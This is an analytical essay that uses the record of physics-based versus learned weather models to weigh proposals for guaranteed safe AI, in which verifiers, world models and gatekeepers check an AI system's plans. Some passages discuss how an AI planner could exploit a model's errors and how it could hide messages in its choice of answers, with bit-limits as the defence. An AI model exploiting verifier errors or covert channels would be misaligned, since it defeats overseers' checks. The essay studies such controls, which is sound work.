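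Testing can't establish an ε of one in a million for the weather. If N independent trials produce no failures, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/N. To get below one in a million, an operator would need 3 million days without a flood, or about 8,200 years. ERA5 goes back to 1940, which is fewer than 32,000 days. If a model never failed on any of them, the bound on its failure rate would be roughly one in 10,000, which gives an assurance of 0.90 over 1,000 days. This overstates the assurance, because successive days are not independent and the climate has changed since 1940.

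So the remaining factor of 100 has to come from outside the record, for example from a physical argument about how much water the air can hold. An explicit model can contain such an argument, whereas the operator of a black-box model has only its test results.

Wang and colleagues warn that a planner searching for the best plan can favour actions whose results the model predicts too optimistically. Suppose 100 release plans would all lead to the same flood level, and the model's predictions for them have independent errors with a standard deviation of 10 cm. The plan that appears safest will, on average, produce a flood about 25 cm higher than predicted. An ε that engineers measured on ordinary plans would be too low for the plans the planner picks.

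This problem is less severe for weather, because the same rain falls whichever plan the operator chooses. The planner can't favour plans for which the rain forecast happens to be too low, so it can exploit only errors in the model of the river and the dam. If the AI system's actions affected almost everything in the model, it could exploit nearly any error.

### The objection from chaos

Weather is the textbook example of chaos, which suggests an objection to guaranteed safe AI. If small errors grow until a forecast is worthless after a couple of weeks, how can any world model support a guarantee about a chaotic world?

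Dalrymple and colleagues answer that the model can include its own uncertainty instead of predicting exactly what will happen, and the verifier can carry that uncertainty into the guarantee. This answer is correct but incomplete. The operator needed to know only that no more than 65 million cubic metres of water would arrive, not where the storm would strike.

But the bound also has to be narrow enough to act on. Suppose the town needs at least 50 million cubic metres in the reservoir for drinking water. A fixed release plan must then avoid both overflow at the highest possible inflow and shortage at the lowest, and this can work only if

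highest inflow − lowest inflow ≤ 100 − 50

Five days ahead, the difference is 65 − 15 = 50, which just fits. Ten days ahead, forecasters might only be able to say that between 20 and 110 million will arrive. The difference is then 90, so no fixed plan can pass, whatever the starting level. The verifier would correctly reject every plan, including keeping the gates shut, which would not help the operator choose one.

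Ammann accepts that this can happen. In The Cognitive Revolution interview, she gives the example of a screening tool for new chemicals whose model of toxicity is so simple that the tool always returns "uncertain", so nobody may make any of them. She sees a constant effort to improve the models so they can be less conservative.

The operator can instead verify a rule for responding to events, rather than a fixed plan. Suppose the inflow on any one day will be between 2 and 11 million, and the river can carry 6 million a day. The rule is to release each day's inflow, up to 6 million. If the reservoir starts at 50 million, it never falls below that and gains at most 5 million a day, so it holds at most 100 million after ten days. The rule passes with the same forecast under which every fixed plan failed, because the operator can measure the inflow as it arrives and still has time to act.

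This safety depends on spare storage, so the reservoir has to start at its minimum level. Not every system has enough storage. In the stormwater study, the pond risked overflowing by at least 0.25 feet (about 8 cm) at most levels of confidence, even if it started empty. No way of operating the pond could remove that risk, so the result is useful to the people who build ponds rather than those who run them. *A Risk-Sensitive Finite-Time Reachability Approach for Safety of Stochastic Dynamic Systems* concludes that the pond is probably too small.

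Chaos can also degrade a forecast only so far, which helps the verifier. However fast the errors grow, the verifier still knows what range of weather is possible at that place and season. An engineer can design for that whole range, just as one can prove that a bridge will withstand an earthquake of a given size without predicting when it will come. But if the engineer takes the range from past records, an unprecedented storm can fall outside it, and the proof won't cover that storm.

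For this reason, the proposal includes monitoring after deployment. If 12 million cubic metres arrived in one day, an assumption behind the proof would have failed, and the system should switch to a more cautious backup. With an explicit model, engineers know which assumption to watch, but whether the warning comes in time depends on the river.

However, one critic in the online discussion argued that conservatism helps little unless the model is already good at telling dangerous cases from safe ones. The reservoir example supports this. If the model couldn't distinguish an approaching storm from drizzle, the operator would have to prepare for a storm every day, and the town would never have more than the minimum in reserve. A learned model that forecast the rain a day further ahead would let the operator keep more water, if someone could put a trustworthy bound around its forecasts.

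Dalrymple wrote in the 2024 thesis that early applications should be "not swamped by sensitivity to initial conditions", but included climate and weather prediction among the candidates, especially for comparing interventions. The programme has since changed direction. According to its *Safeguarded AI* page, ARIA now expects the first efforts to be in cybersecurity and microelectronics, where the models have to describe systems that people designed.

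## Does the weather result show that explicit world models cannot compete?

ARIA's turn towards software and microchips is roughly what a sceptic about explicit world models would have predicted. If people can write accurate models only of things that people designed, a safety plan that needs such models won't cover much of the world. The history of weather forecasting gives the sceptic an argument for this view. Explicit models had known equations, decades of expert work and supercomputers, and still lost on most scores. To turn that loss into a case against guaranteed safe AI, the sceptic has to add:

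1. If explicit models lose where they have these advantages, they will lose by more where they lack them.
2. They lack them in the areas that matter most to AI safety. Nobody has equations for how a person responds to persuasion, or how a government reacts to a threat.
3. A guarantee is only as good as the world model behind it. In those areas guaranteed safe AI will therefore produce false guarantees, or forbid almost everything, or depend on a learned model that nobody can read.

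The sociologist Salganik (2024) comes close to the first half of this argument in *Pre-read for Wednesday, February 21*, a handout for a university class. Salganik treats GraphCast as another example of Sutton's bitter lesson and asks whether sociologists could also "leapfrog" the theory and learn straight from data. Salganik also asks whether economists could do the same for the International Monetary Fund's projections, which are roughly a one-year weather forecast for the world economy. Salganik poses these only as questions, admits to exaggerating the contrasts, and raises doubts, such as whether GraphCast could cope with a climate with more carbon dioxide.

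Salganik doesn't discuss AI safety. The claim that explicit models would lose by more elsewhere and the conclusion about guaranteed safe AI reconstruct what a sceptic could say. The critics of guaranteed safe AI discussed below make other arguments, but the weather record helps to test several of them.

### How much does the world model have to predict?

One critic on LessWrong, a forum used by many AI safety researchers, thinks the proposal by Dalrymple and colleagues needs a readable model that predicts the world nearly as well as the AI it checks. The critic doubts that anyone could build one, even with vast amounts of AI labour.

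The test case is computer security. Suppose an AI system writes code, and a verifier has to block any code that exploits a *zero-day*, a software flaw that the software's makers don't yet know about. If the world model can't tell such code from harmless code, a cautious verifier has to block both. The critic thinks the model would need to be nearly as intelligent as the AI to tell them apart.

The example comes from an earlier discussion of *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, which explains Dalrymple's plan ("davidad" is Dalrymple's online name). A commenter there asked how a verifier could guarantee even that a screen correctly shows which program a computer is running, and whether the world model would have to contain every zero-day. Another commenter suggested that the verifier could reject any action it can't clear with high confidence. If it did so during training too, the AI would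 learn to prefer simple actions that are easy to check. The verifier would then only have to prove that an action is very unlikely to exploit a flaw in the computer, not that the computer has no flaws. The first commenter agreed that this is easier, but still doubted that anyone would soon manage it for an AI that does useful work.

Joar Skalse, a co-author of the paper, replied to the LessWrong critic that the world model needs to predict much less than the AI does. It has to predict only the variables that matter to the safety specification, and only for the outputs the AI might produce. People already prove that a cryptographic protocol is secure, on stated assumptions, without modelling the people who use it. A proof that an AI system will never copy itself to another computer, or never tamper with a particular sensor, might also need only a small model.

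The critic replied that almost anything can influence a safety variable, so predicting it may be as hard as predicting everything else. Where the property is narrow, ordinary tools for checking software may already be enough. A world model is worth building only if it lets people check something interesting that those tools can't. Skalse's candidate is a detailed model of the human body that could show whether a new chemical is safe to swallow. Developers could use it to check an AI that designs medicines, even if the model leaves out many things the AI has learned.

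Skalse also used chess to show why checking can be easier than playing. Suppose developers want to be sure that nobody can beat their chess program within four moves. They could hire strong players, but the players might miss a winning line. Or they could train a second network to predict only the position that follows each move, which is far easier than playing well, and use it to search every line. If the program always gives the same reply to the same position, only the opponent's moves branch. With about 30 legal moves each time, there are about 30⁴ = 810,000 lines, few enough for a computer to check them all. Skalse grants that this is not an absolute proof, because the second network will make some errors and the chess program might steer towards them.

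The weather result gives some support to both sides. WeatherNext Cyclones shows that a model can predict the variable that matters, in this case hurricane winds, while leaving out most of the detail, which supports Skalse's view. But it is a learned model, and physics-based models need a much finer grid to compete. Shortcuts of this kind seem easier to learn from data than to derive from physics.

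How much a model can leave out depends largely on whether the details cancel. Suppose a million households each use 1 kW of electricity on average, with independent variations of about 1 kW. Total demand then averages 1,000,000 kW and varies by only about √1,000,000 × 1 = 1,000 kW, or 0.1%, so a model of the power grid can ignore individual households. In a heatwave, the variations are no longer independent because everyone turns on the air conditioning together, but an engineer can include the heatwave in the model. The details of software don't cancel in this way when the task is to find a zero-day vulnerability, because one faulty line of code among millions can decide the outcome.

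Nora Ammann draws a similar boundary in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. She thinks the approach suits power grids and supply chains, but is less suited to problems that depend on what individual people do, when the law of large numbers doesn't smooth out their behaviour. She also prefers domains that scientists understand well and that chaos doesn't dominate. Weather is well understood but dominated by chaos, so explicit models' loss there doesn't count directly against them in the domains she has in mind.

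### Does the proposal only move the problem?

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a software-testing library with about a million users, argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that adding a world model doesn't solve the safety problem, because someone still has to show that the model matches the real world closely enough. Hatfield-Dodds would rather researchers spent the time listing the threats they worry about and examining each one directly.

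Ammann replies that every safety plan relies on assumptions about the world, and an explicit model at least lets people examine them. Because the IFS is an explicit model, some of its errors were much easier to find, such as the one that the mass fixer corrects. Others, such as its poor forecasts of hurricane winds, showed up only when forecasts were compared with the actual weather.

In the comments on Ammann's post, Hatfield-Dodds went further and called it "risible" to claim that bounds can be both sound and tight enough to be useful. Hatfield-Dodds also thought that monitoring an AI system after deployment was an excellent idea, but pointless for anyone who believed they had a guarantee. The remark about monitoring seems unfair, because the guarantee holds only if the world model is right, and monitoring is how the operator finds out that it isn't. The dispute about bounds can be settled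 only by building something, and Hatfield-Dodds asked for a demonstration project instead of more papers.

Hatfield-Dodds makes a more damaging complaint about scope. He says advocates point to closed, well-understood domains when asked whether the approach is feasible, but say that near-future AI needs rigorous guarantees when asked why it matters. Ammann does limit the scope, excluding chatbots, for example. She argues that many narrow applications would still add up, because verified software, power grids and water supplies would leave a hostile person or AI system with fewer ways to do harm. Another commenter asked how much economically valuable work AI systems could do if people used them only where such guarantees are possible.

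The same question arises for the argument from weather. If advocates of explicit world models don't promise a model of human persuasion, showing that such a model would be bad doesn't refute them. But some other safety plan would still need to deal with the dangers that arise through persuasion.

Hatfield-Dodds also claims, without mentioning weather, that explicit software won't outperform machine learning at the things machine learning does best. The weather result bears this out almost perfectly. But this is an argument against building explicit tools *instead of* generally capable AI, and in guaranteed safe AI a learned system still performs the task. At the dam, it would propose the releases, perhaps using the best learned forecast available, and the explicit model would only have to check them, whereas IFS and GraphCast competed to do the same job.

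Steve Omohundro, another co-author of the paper, describes the checker as a "gatekeeper". The AI system can reason in any way, but it must submit its plan with a proof that the plan meets the specification. Checking a finished proof takes little computation, however hard the proof was to find. This greatly reduces the work of verification but not of modelling, because a valid proof is no use to the town if the model describes its river incorrectly.

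### Knowing the laws and being able to use them

Andrew Dickson, a critic of formal verification as an approach to AI safety, argues that physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of rules from which a verifier could deduce what will happen. Even with such rules, nobody could measure the starting state in enough detail. In 2022 researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single, specially simplified cell, which was close to the limit of what was possible. A human body has about 36 trillion cells. A Google team that mapped about a millionth of a human brain produced 1.4 petabytes of data.

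Dickson also looks at what engineers' proofs cover in practice. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars, engineers verified that software bugs would not make the lander fail, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis puts software at roughly a fifth of the risk. On those figures, perfect software would cut the chance of failure from about 50% to about 40%.

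Omohundro answers that physicists do know the relevant laws. The standard model of particle physics and general relativity together cover everything in everyday life, and each branch of engineering has its own formal models of larger things. Engineers also don't have to verify whatever they happen to find, because they can design systems with proofs in mind. And a proof doesn't have to simulate anything. His example is a weight on a spring, which obeys

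m · a = −k · x

where m is the mass, a the acceleration, x the distance from the resting point and k the stiffness of the spring. The energy is E = ½mv² + ½kx², with v the speed. It changes at the rate v · (ma + kx), which is zero by the first equation, so E stays constant. Since ½mv² can't be negative,

|x| ≤ √(2E/k)

at every future moment. Someone who knows the energy therefore knows how far the weight can ever move, without knowing where it will be at any given time. This is just the kind of result that a verifier wants.

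Others in that discussion doubted how far the method extends. One pointed out that a person who knew only the fundamental laws could never work out in detail how water freezes under high pressure. Engineers instead use approximations that each suit one job, and they find them with the help of measurements. A quantum chemist who commented on *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment* similarly reported that simulating the quantum behaviour of atomic nuclei in a cube one nanometre wide takes days on hundreds of processor cores.

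The weather case mostly supports these doubts. Salganik recounts that scientists already knew the relevant physical laws around 1900. When Lewis Fry Richardson tried to forecast with them in the 1910s, he lacked the data, and his hand calculations ran slower than the weather. Computing power grew about ten-billion-fold between 1950 and 2000, but the IFS still has to use parameterisations for clouds.

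The weather case gives Omohundro's position more support on missing data. ECMWF's observations leave most of the atmosphere unmeasured, yet its forecasts are useful for a week or more. A model can therefore be useful with incomplete data, though the gaps limit how far ahead it can predict.

Conservation laws, however, give weaker limits for the air than for a spring. If all the water vapour in the atmosphere fell at once, it would cover the Earth to a depth of about 25 mm. The 2024 storm in Dubai dropped about 60 mm in 12 hours, because the wind kept bringing in more vapour. Conservation of water is exact, but it puts a useful limit on the rain in one city only if there is also a known limit on how much vapour the wind can bring in.

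Engineers, unlike forecasters, can change the system until a simple model is enough. Dickson thinks that proving a DNA synthesis machine can't make anything harmful would require simulating the human body. Omohundro would instead have the machine make only sequences that a biosafety board has approved. The world model then needs to describe only the machine and no biology, although the board still has to judge the sequences.

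Ammann suggests a check that uses far less biology than Dickson expects. To show that a virus can't infect people, a program would test every pairing of a viral protein with a protein on the surface of human cells, to see whether any pair could let the virus in. It wouldn't need to simulate a patient. The check would block some useful gene therapies, and Ammann says the wider defence system she would build on it is beyond current capabilities. But if the check worked, it would be a cautious explicit model of something nobody can predict in detail.

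### The learned models had advantages too

The weakest step in the argument from weather is the claim that explicit models would lose to learned models by a wider margin in other domains. This claim is based on the advantages that explicit models have in weather forecasting but would lack elsewhere. Learned models would also lack some of their advantages elsewhere, most importantly their data.

A simple case shows why this matters. In linear regression, where a model predicts by adding up weighted inputs, fitting p weights to n independent examples adds an average squared error of

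σ² · p / n

where σ² is the variance of the noise in the data. If the model's built-in rules are wrong, they add a further error b² that no amount of data removes. Compare a model with 100 weights and no built-in rules with two explicit models, each with 2 adjustable numbers. One has good rules (b² = 0.04) and the other has poor ones (b² = 0.25). With σ² = 1, the errors are:

| Independent examples | Explicit, good rules | Explicit, poor rules | Flexible, no rules |
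|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.050 | 0.260 | 0.500 |
| 1,000 | 0.042 | 0.252 | 0.100 |
| 10,000 | 0.040 | 0.250 | 0.010 |

With 10,000 examples, a learned model does better than even good rules, but with only 200 it does worse than even poor ones. Neural networks don't follow this formula exactly, and often need less data than their number of weights suggests, but they face the same trade-off.

Weather resembles the bottom row. GraphCast trained on 39 years of ERA5, which contain about 57,000 states of the atmosphere six hours apart. Because the network applies the same functions at all 40,962 nodes of its mesh, it gets thousands of local examples from every state. The records also share one format and have no gaps, because a physics-based model filled them in. By contrast, the official quarterly figures for US economic output begin in 1947 and cover about 320 quarters. A learned model of recessions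 has very few examples and may do no better than an economist's rough equations.

Weather was close to a best case for both kinds of model, because it had the equations that explicit models need and the data that learned models need. In a field that lacks both, either kind of model could outperform the other.

There is plenty of data on some kinds of human behaviour, though. Language models have trained on an enormous amount of human writing, and no explicit model of conversation performs nearly as well. For ordinary conversation, the sceptic's claim that explicit models would lose by more than they do in weather forecasting seems right. But nobody has a large record of how people respond to an AI system that is more persuasive than anyone they have met, and a safety guarantee would have to cover those responses.

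### Where AI safety differs from weather

Data are only one of the differences. Here "favours" means that the change from weather hurts the other kind of model more:

| Feature | Weather | Markets, politics and persuasion | The difference favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governing rules | Physicists know them | Mostly unknown | Learned models |
| Records | Decades of them, worldwide, in one format | Plentiful for everyday behaviour, thin for crises | Explicit models, in crises |
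| Feedback | Every day | Often years later | Explicit models, slightly |
| Stability | The same laws throughout | Rules and habits change | Explicit models, if someone knows the new rules |
| Opponents | None | Common, and the AI system may be one | Explicit models, where a proof covers the attack |
| Effect of a forecast | None on the weather | Often changes the outcome | Explicit models, if someone knows the causes |
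| Measure of success | Usually the average score | No disaster | Explicit models, if the bound is sound |

ECMWF gets feedback on a ten-day forecast within ten days, while someone who predicts an AI system's effect on a country's politics over ten years gets one result per decade. Such slow feedback is a serious problem for a learned model, which contains little beyond what it learned from past results. With an explicit model, modellers can also test the parts separately. A hydrologist, for instance, can measure the flow through one gate without waiting for a flood. But explicit models need feedback more than they seem to. Modellers tune the IFS against observations, and without such tests a plausible set of equations could be wrong for a long time before anyone noticed.

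Air obeys the same laws now as it did in 1979, but when researchers started learned models in a warmer climate than the one they had trained on, the models drifted back towards their training climate. Keeping some of the physical equations doesn't entirely solve this problem. AI World's *The forecasting problem AI has solved, and the one it hasn't* (2026) notes that the hybrid NeuralGCM doesn't extrapolate to substantially different climates, because its learned parts never trained on them. In human affairs, the rules also change. When a parliament raises a tax, an economist can change one line of an explicit model the same day, though they still have to guess how taxpayers will respond, while a neural network needs new data first.

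Weather forecasting has no opponent searching for inputs that make the model fail. If a controller fails on one input in a billion and receives a thousand random inputs a day, it will fail about once in 2,700 years, and almost any test will miss the fault. An opponent who can search for the bad input needs to find it only once. Against such an opponent, a proof is much more useful than a good average, because it covers every input, including those the opponent would choose. Ammann cites seL4, the core of an operating system, which its developers verified completely in this way. Such a proof doesn't cover attacks that the model leaves out, such as tampering with the hardware, which is Dickson's earlier point about Perseverance.

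**Forecasts that change the outcome.** Wiblin describes the "Scientist AI" proposed by Yoshua Bengio, another co-author of the paper, as a predictor with no goals, like a weather model that doesn't care what the weather is. The weather doesn't care about the model either, but people often do. Suppose 10% of a bank's customers would withdraw their savings in a bad week if nobody published a forecast, and that publishing a forecast of p% frightens others, so that the total becomes

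w = 10 + 0.8p

A network trained on weeks without published forecasts predicts that 10% of depositors will withdraw. Once the bank publishes that forecast, 18% withdraw, because each percentage point in the forecast adds 0.8 points to withdrawals. Only a forecast of 50% would come true. The 0.8 can't be estimated from the old data, however many weeks they cover, because nobody had published a forecast before. An explicit model can at least include a parameter for this number, so that an auditor can see that it is missing or assumed. Somebody still has to measure it by experiment, which might cause a bank run.

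Performance on the most extreme weather matters more to a verifier than the average score. Zhang and colleagues thought the IFS had clearly stayed ahead there, but the later studies found learned ensembles ahead on record heat and cold. Advocates of explicit models therefore can't claim that these models are reliably better at extremes, but the models do let someone state a bound and argue for it.

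Most of these differences help explicit models only under some condition, usually that someone knows the rules. People do know the rules for software, a chip or the water balance of a reservoir, so the record of the IFS is weak evidence of how explicit models would fare there. In markets and politics, people mostly don't know them. A learned model would lose much of the advantage it had in weather, but an explicit model might have little to offer instead. Both could be too poor to support a guarantee, so the sceptic's conclusion could still hold in such areas, even though the comparison with weather doesn't establish it.

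### Persuasion without a model of people

Persuasion looks like the sceptic's best case. A commenter on Ammann's post asked how anyone could produce a sound model of human psychology, or specify that an AI system must not exploit it. The post contains a partial answer that requires no such model, which is to limit how much the AI system can communicate.

Suppose the verifier accepts a solution only with a proof that it is correct and unique. The AI system can then either give that solution or decline, a choice that carries one *bit* of information. It can't hide a message in the wording, because only one answer is possible. If the verifier instead accepted any of 1,024 solutions, the choice among them could carry log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits. Ammann would allow some choice among solutions where uniqueness is too hard to prove, as long as the total stays below a limit.

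At one bit per answer, a thousand answers carry at most 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters of ordinary text. This bound doesn't depend on predicting anyone's reaction, so a learned model that predicts people better wouldn't make it obsolete. It works only for tasks whose answers a program can check, which rules out conversation. Information could also leak in other ways, such as through how long the AI system takes to reply. Someone would also have to choose the limit, and nobody yet knows how many bits a person can safely receive from a hostile AI.

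## Can learning or AI authors keep explicit models competitive?

Many weather and climate researchers now combine explicit and learned models, which the sceptic's argument treats as rivals. Some put a neural network inside a physics-based model, and others use a learned forecast to steer one. A third group has machines search for new equations that people can read. Their results are the best available evidence on how much accuracy modellers lose by keeping part of a model readable.

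### NeuralGCM: equations for the wind, a network for the clouds

Google's NeuralGCM keeps the equations for the large-scale flow of air and replaces the parameterisations with a neural network. Kochkov, Yuval and colleagues (2023), in *Neural General Circulation Models for Weather and Climate*, describe the atmosphere by seven quantities: two that together give the horizontal wind, plus temperature, surface pressure, water vapour, cloud water and cloud ice. The program changes them at the rate

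∂x/∂t = D(x) + N(x, s)

Here x is the state of the atmosphere, and D stands for the usual equations of motion, heat and moisture, solved on a coarse grid. N is the network, which supplies the effects of clouds, radiation, rain and small-scale turbulence. It also receives s, the outside conditions (sunlight, sea surface temperature and sea ice).

The network processes one vertical column of air at a time, using the same weights everywhere on Earth. Its inputs are the values in that column and how steeply they change horizontally. A storm 1,000 km away can therefore affect its output only after the equations have carried the storm's influence to that column. GraphCast doesn't have this restriction because its long links join places thousands of kilometres apart.

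Earlier hybrids often became unstable or drifted, perhaps because researchers trained the network separately and then inserted it into a finished model. Kochkov and colleagues trained the network and the equations together. They wrote a solver in which every step is differentiable, so the program can calculate how a slight change in any weight would alter the forecast days later. They began training with six-hour forecasts and extended them to up to five days, which required working backwards through hundreds of steps.

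Joint training makes a model harder to audit. Suppose clouds warm the air in some region by 0.3 °C over a few hours, and solving the equations on a coarse grid introduces a cooling error of 0.1 °C. A network trained only on the effect of clouds would add 0.3 °C. One trained jointly with the equations would learn to add 0.4 °C, because that gives a better forecast. Its output combines the effect of clouds with a correction for the solver's error, and an auditor can't separate the two from that number alone.

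In 732 forecasts from 2020, the highest-resolution version of NeuralGCM and GraphCast had the smallest errors over the first one to three days. NeuralGCM's ensemble had a better CRPS than the IFS ensemble for almost all variables, heights and lead times up to 15 days. NeuralGCM therefore kept the equations with little or no loss of accuracy compared with the learned models of the time. But it started from ERA5 and was scored against it, which gave it advantages over an operational forecast. The comparison also predates the learned ensembles that lead the scorecards today.

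Some benefits of the equations appeared outside the main scores. NeuralGCM's forecasts were sharper than GraphCast's, despite a coarser grid, and kept wind and pressure in better balance, though HRES did slightly better than NeuralGCM on both. When Kochkov and colleagues trained both models on data up to 2017 and tested them on each of the next five years, GraphCast's errors tended to grow in later years, while NeuralGCM's showed no clear trend.

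### What the equations let people check and repair

NeuralGCM's treatment of water shows what stays readable. Because the equations account for all the water that the wind carries, any water that the network removes from a column must have left through the ground. For each column,

P − E = water removed by N

where P is precipitation and E is evaporation. If the network removes 12 mm in a day, then 12 mm more fell as rain than rose as vapour. The first version could not separate the two, so the day might have had 15 mm of rain and 3 mm of evaporation, or 20 and 8.

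*AIMIP Phase 1* describes a newer version in which a learned component predicts evaporation, and the program adds this to precipitation minus evaporation (P − E) to get the rain. GraphCast outputs rainfall directly, and nothing forces it to match the water lost from the air. *Hierarchical Testing of a Hybrid Machine Learning-Physics Global Atmosphere Model* (2026) runs idealised experiments on another successor, which was trained on satellite measurements of precipitation as well as on ERA5.

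The equations also helped when something went wrong. Kochkov and colleagues ran a coarse version for 40 years from 37 starting dates, giving it the observed sea temperatures, and only 22 of the runs reached the end. Later users held the global average surface pressure fixed. This pressure is the weight of the atmosphere divided by the Earth's area, so fixing it keeps the total amount of air constant. *Benchmarking atmospheric circulation variability in an AI emulator, ACE2* (2025) reports that with this change, all 37 runs from 1980 to 2023 stayed stable. Like ECMWF's mass fixer, this repair was possible because the program had a variable for the quantity that was going wrong.

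The learned part still limits what people can use NeuralGCM for. The model responded plausibly in several respects when the team warmed the sea by 1 or 2 °C, but not when they warmed it by 4 °C. *Benchmarking Regional Thermodynamic Trends in an AI emulator, ACE2* (2025) notes that NeuralGCM also has no input for greenhouse gases or aerosols and no separate land component. A user can therefore study the effect of doubling carbon dioxide only indirectly, by supplying warmer sea temperatures that another model has predicted.

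Resolution was another limit, since even the finest version has grid points about 78 km apart. *One2N* (2026) refines its output to a grid ten times finer without changing the original network.

### Steering a physics-based model with a learned one

Canada's weather service, Environment and Climate Change Canada, kept its whole physics-based model, GEM, and used a learned forecast to correct it. In *Leveraging data-driven weather models for improving numerical weather prediction skill*, Husain, Separovic and colleagues (2024) first examined where the learned model GraphCast was better than GEM. GraphCast's forecasts lose fine detail, and by around the third day they fully represent only features larger than about 2,500 km. When the team removed the same detail from GEM's forecasts, GraphCast's lead shrank to between a third and a half of its former size. Part of the lead had come from blurring,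 but GraphCast was still better at the largest scales.

So the team took only the largest scales from GraphCast. At every time step, the program adjusts GEM's wind and temperature by

F_new = F_GEM + ω · [F_GraphCast − F_GEM]_large

The brackets contain the difference between the two forecasts after a filter has removed everything smaller than 2,250 km. ω is the length of a time step divided by 12 hours, or about 0.01 for GEM's 7.5-minute steps. If GEM's average temperature over a region the size of Europe is 4 °C below GraphCast's, the first step raises it by 0.04 °C. With no other changes, the gap would shrink to about 1.5 °C after 12 hours. Meteorologists call this method *spectral nudging* because the filter works on a spectrum of wavelengths.

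The team tuned the method by trial and error. Nudging at a quarter of the strength blurred the forecast, because the result became an average of two forecasts that disagreed. Nudging humidity made forecasts of tropical cyclone strength less accurate, so they didn't nudge it. They also didn't nudge the stratosphere, where GraphCast is weak, or the air near the ground, where the version they used has few levels.

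The nudged model stayed accurate 12 to 18 hours longer than GEM alone. It predicted the tracks of tropical cyclones better than GEM did, and their strength about as well. GraphCast's forecasts of the strongest winds over North America were about 3 m/s too low, but the nudged model didn't have this extra error because GEM still produced the winds near the ground. The gains were about half as large in summer as in winter, and summer forecasts for higher levels of the atmosphere over Asia became worse. In this first version, each forecast took about 25% more computation with nudging.

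The system went into operation in spring 2026, after more than a year of testing. It follows GEML, a learned model that the weather service built from GraphCast's published code. Separovic lists GEML's training data as ERA5 up to 2015, ECMWF's analyses for 2016–2018 and Canada's own for 2019–2023. Canadians should get a six-day forecast as accurate as the old five-day one, according to CHAT News Today's *Environment Canada to use AI in new weather forecasting model* (2026).

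Environment and Climate Change Canada (2026) gives two reasons for not using GEML alone. GEML forecasts too few variables for daily operations, and it smooths out details that matter for some kinds of extreme weather. Both are limits of the present generation of learned models, and neither would prevent a better one from taking over. Slides by Fortier (2025) describe a Canadian learned model under development, PARADIS, and a plan to replace the nudging method by the end of 2026.

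### Does steering hide the physics?

ECMWF ran the same kind of experiment with the IFS and a specially trained version of AIFS. In *Hybrid weather prediction using spectral nudging toward machine-learning forecasts*, Polichtchouk, Clare and colleagues (2026) made forecasts for every day from June 2024 to February 2026. Nudging extended the IFS's useful forecasts by up to 1.5 days in the tropics and by 12 to 18 hours elsewhere, and used 13% more computing.

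Nudging also prevented some of the worst failures. The team counted a forecast as a bust if its six-day map of highs and lows over a region barely resembled the weather that followed. Over Europe, North America and East Asia together, the IFS had 32 busts and the nudged version had 17.

The purely learned AIFS was still at least as good on most of these measures. It had slightly fewer busts, predicted cyclone tracks slightly better, and was about a day further ahead in the tropics. It also forecast rain and near-ground temperature better for most of the ten days. The nudged IFS did better on near-ground wind for the first five days and on cyclone strength.

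Blurring can't fully explain AIFS's lead in the tropics. In *Hybrid ensemble forecasting combining physics-based and machine-learning predictions through spectral nudging* (2026), the ECMWF team nudged a physics-based ensemble towards AIFS's learned ensemble, which doesn't blur in the same way, and the learned ensemble still forecast the tropics better.

An auditor can see exactly where learning enters a nudged model, because the nudging adds a single term to the equations for wind and temperature. The program can record how strongly this term pulls at each place and time, and a modeller can switch it off. But no physical law justifies the pull, so if the nudged model moves a storm 300 km further east because AIFS did, the equations of the IFS don't explain the shift.

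Nudging could also make it harder to find mistakes in the physics, because it might correct their effects. Polichtchouk and colleagues tested this by doubling the rate at which rising air in the IFS's thunderstorms mixes with the surrounding air, which makes large-scale forecasts worse, particularly in the tropics. With nudging, the change worsened upper-level temperature and wind forecasts only about half as much, but the effect was still easy to detect. Near the ground, the effect on humidity was about the same with or without nudging.

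Nudging might hide a smaller mistake, so the team recommends that developers keep testing changes to the physics without it, as they already do. An auditor would also need to test without nudging, and would then be checking a different model from the one that makes the forecast.

### An equation for clouds that a machine found

The learned part of NeuralGCM and the nudged models is opaque. In *Data-Driven Equation Discovery of a Cloud Cover Parameterization*, Grundner, Beucler and colleagues (2023) instead used learning to produce a readable rule for how much of a grid box 80 km across is cloudy. For training data, they averaged the output of a finer simulation over these boxes. Its grid points were about 2.5 km apart, close enough to represent large storms directly.

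They first trained neural networks to find out which of 24 quantities predict cloud cover best. The top five were relative humidity, cloud ice, cloud water, temperature and the change of humidity with height. Then they gave these five to programs for *symbolic regression*, which search for a formula. Such a program begins with random formulas, keeps those that fit well and are short, combines and alters them, and repeats the process many times. From about 600 results, the team chose one that fitted well, made physical sense and had only 11 adjustable numbers. Its form is

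cloud cover = I₁(humidity, temperature) + I₂(change of humidity with height) − 1/(q_c/a + q_i/b + 1.06)

Here q_c and q_i are the amounts of cloud water and cloud ice, and a and b are fitted constants. A reader can work out what the last term does. With no water or ice, it equals −1/1.06, or about −0.94. At average humidity and temperature, I₁ is 0.44, so the total is negative and the program sets cloud cover to zero. As water or ice increases, the last term approaches zero and cloud cover rises.

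The formula explained 94% of the variation in cloud cover. Its mean squared error was 104, against 30.5 for the best network, which used all 24 quantities. These correspond to typical errors of about 10 and 5.5 percentage points of cloud cover. Readability therefore came with a real loss of accuracy here, unlike in NeuralGCM's comparison with GraphCast. A network using only four quantities also beat the formula, so the formula's simple form must reduce its accuracy, as does its short list of inputs.

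In return, people could check the formula against what they know. More humidity should never mean less cloud if nothing else changes. The slope of the formula with respect to relative humidity, RH, is

a₂ + a₄(RH − 0.60) + ½a₅(T − 257)²

where T is temperature in kelvin and a₂, a₄ and a₅ are fitted numbers, all positive. At a temperature of 257 K, the slope becomes negative when RH falls below 0.60 − a₂/a₄ = 0.32. Grundner and colleagues therefore had the program use the humidity at which the slope is zero whenever the real value is lower. This affected about 1% of cases and did not reduce accuracy. The network that used all 24 quantities broke the same rule when humidity was above 95%, and the team thought it would be difficult to repair in this way.

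The formula also adapted to new data faster than the networks. Every model did badly on ERA5 without adjustment. After the team refitted each one to a single column of air at a single moment, the formula had an error of 148 and the best networks about 200. With a year of data from that column, the best networks again had lower errors than the formula. The regression example showed the same trade-off between built-in rules and data.

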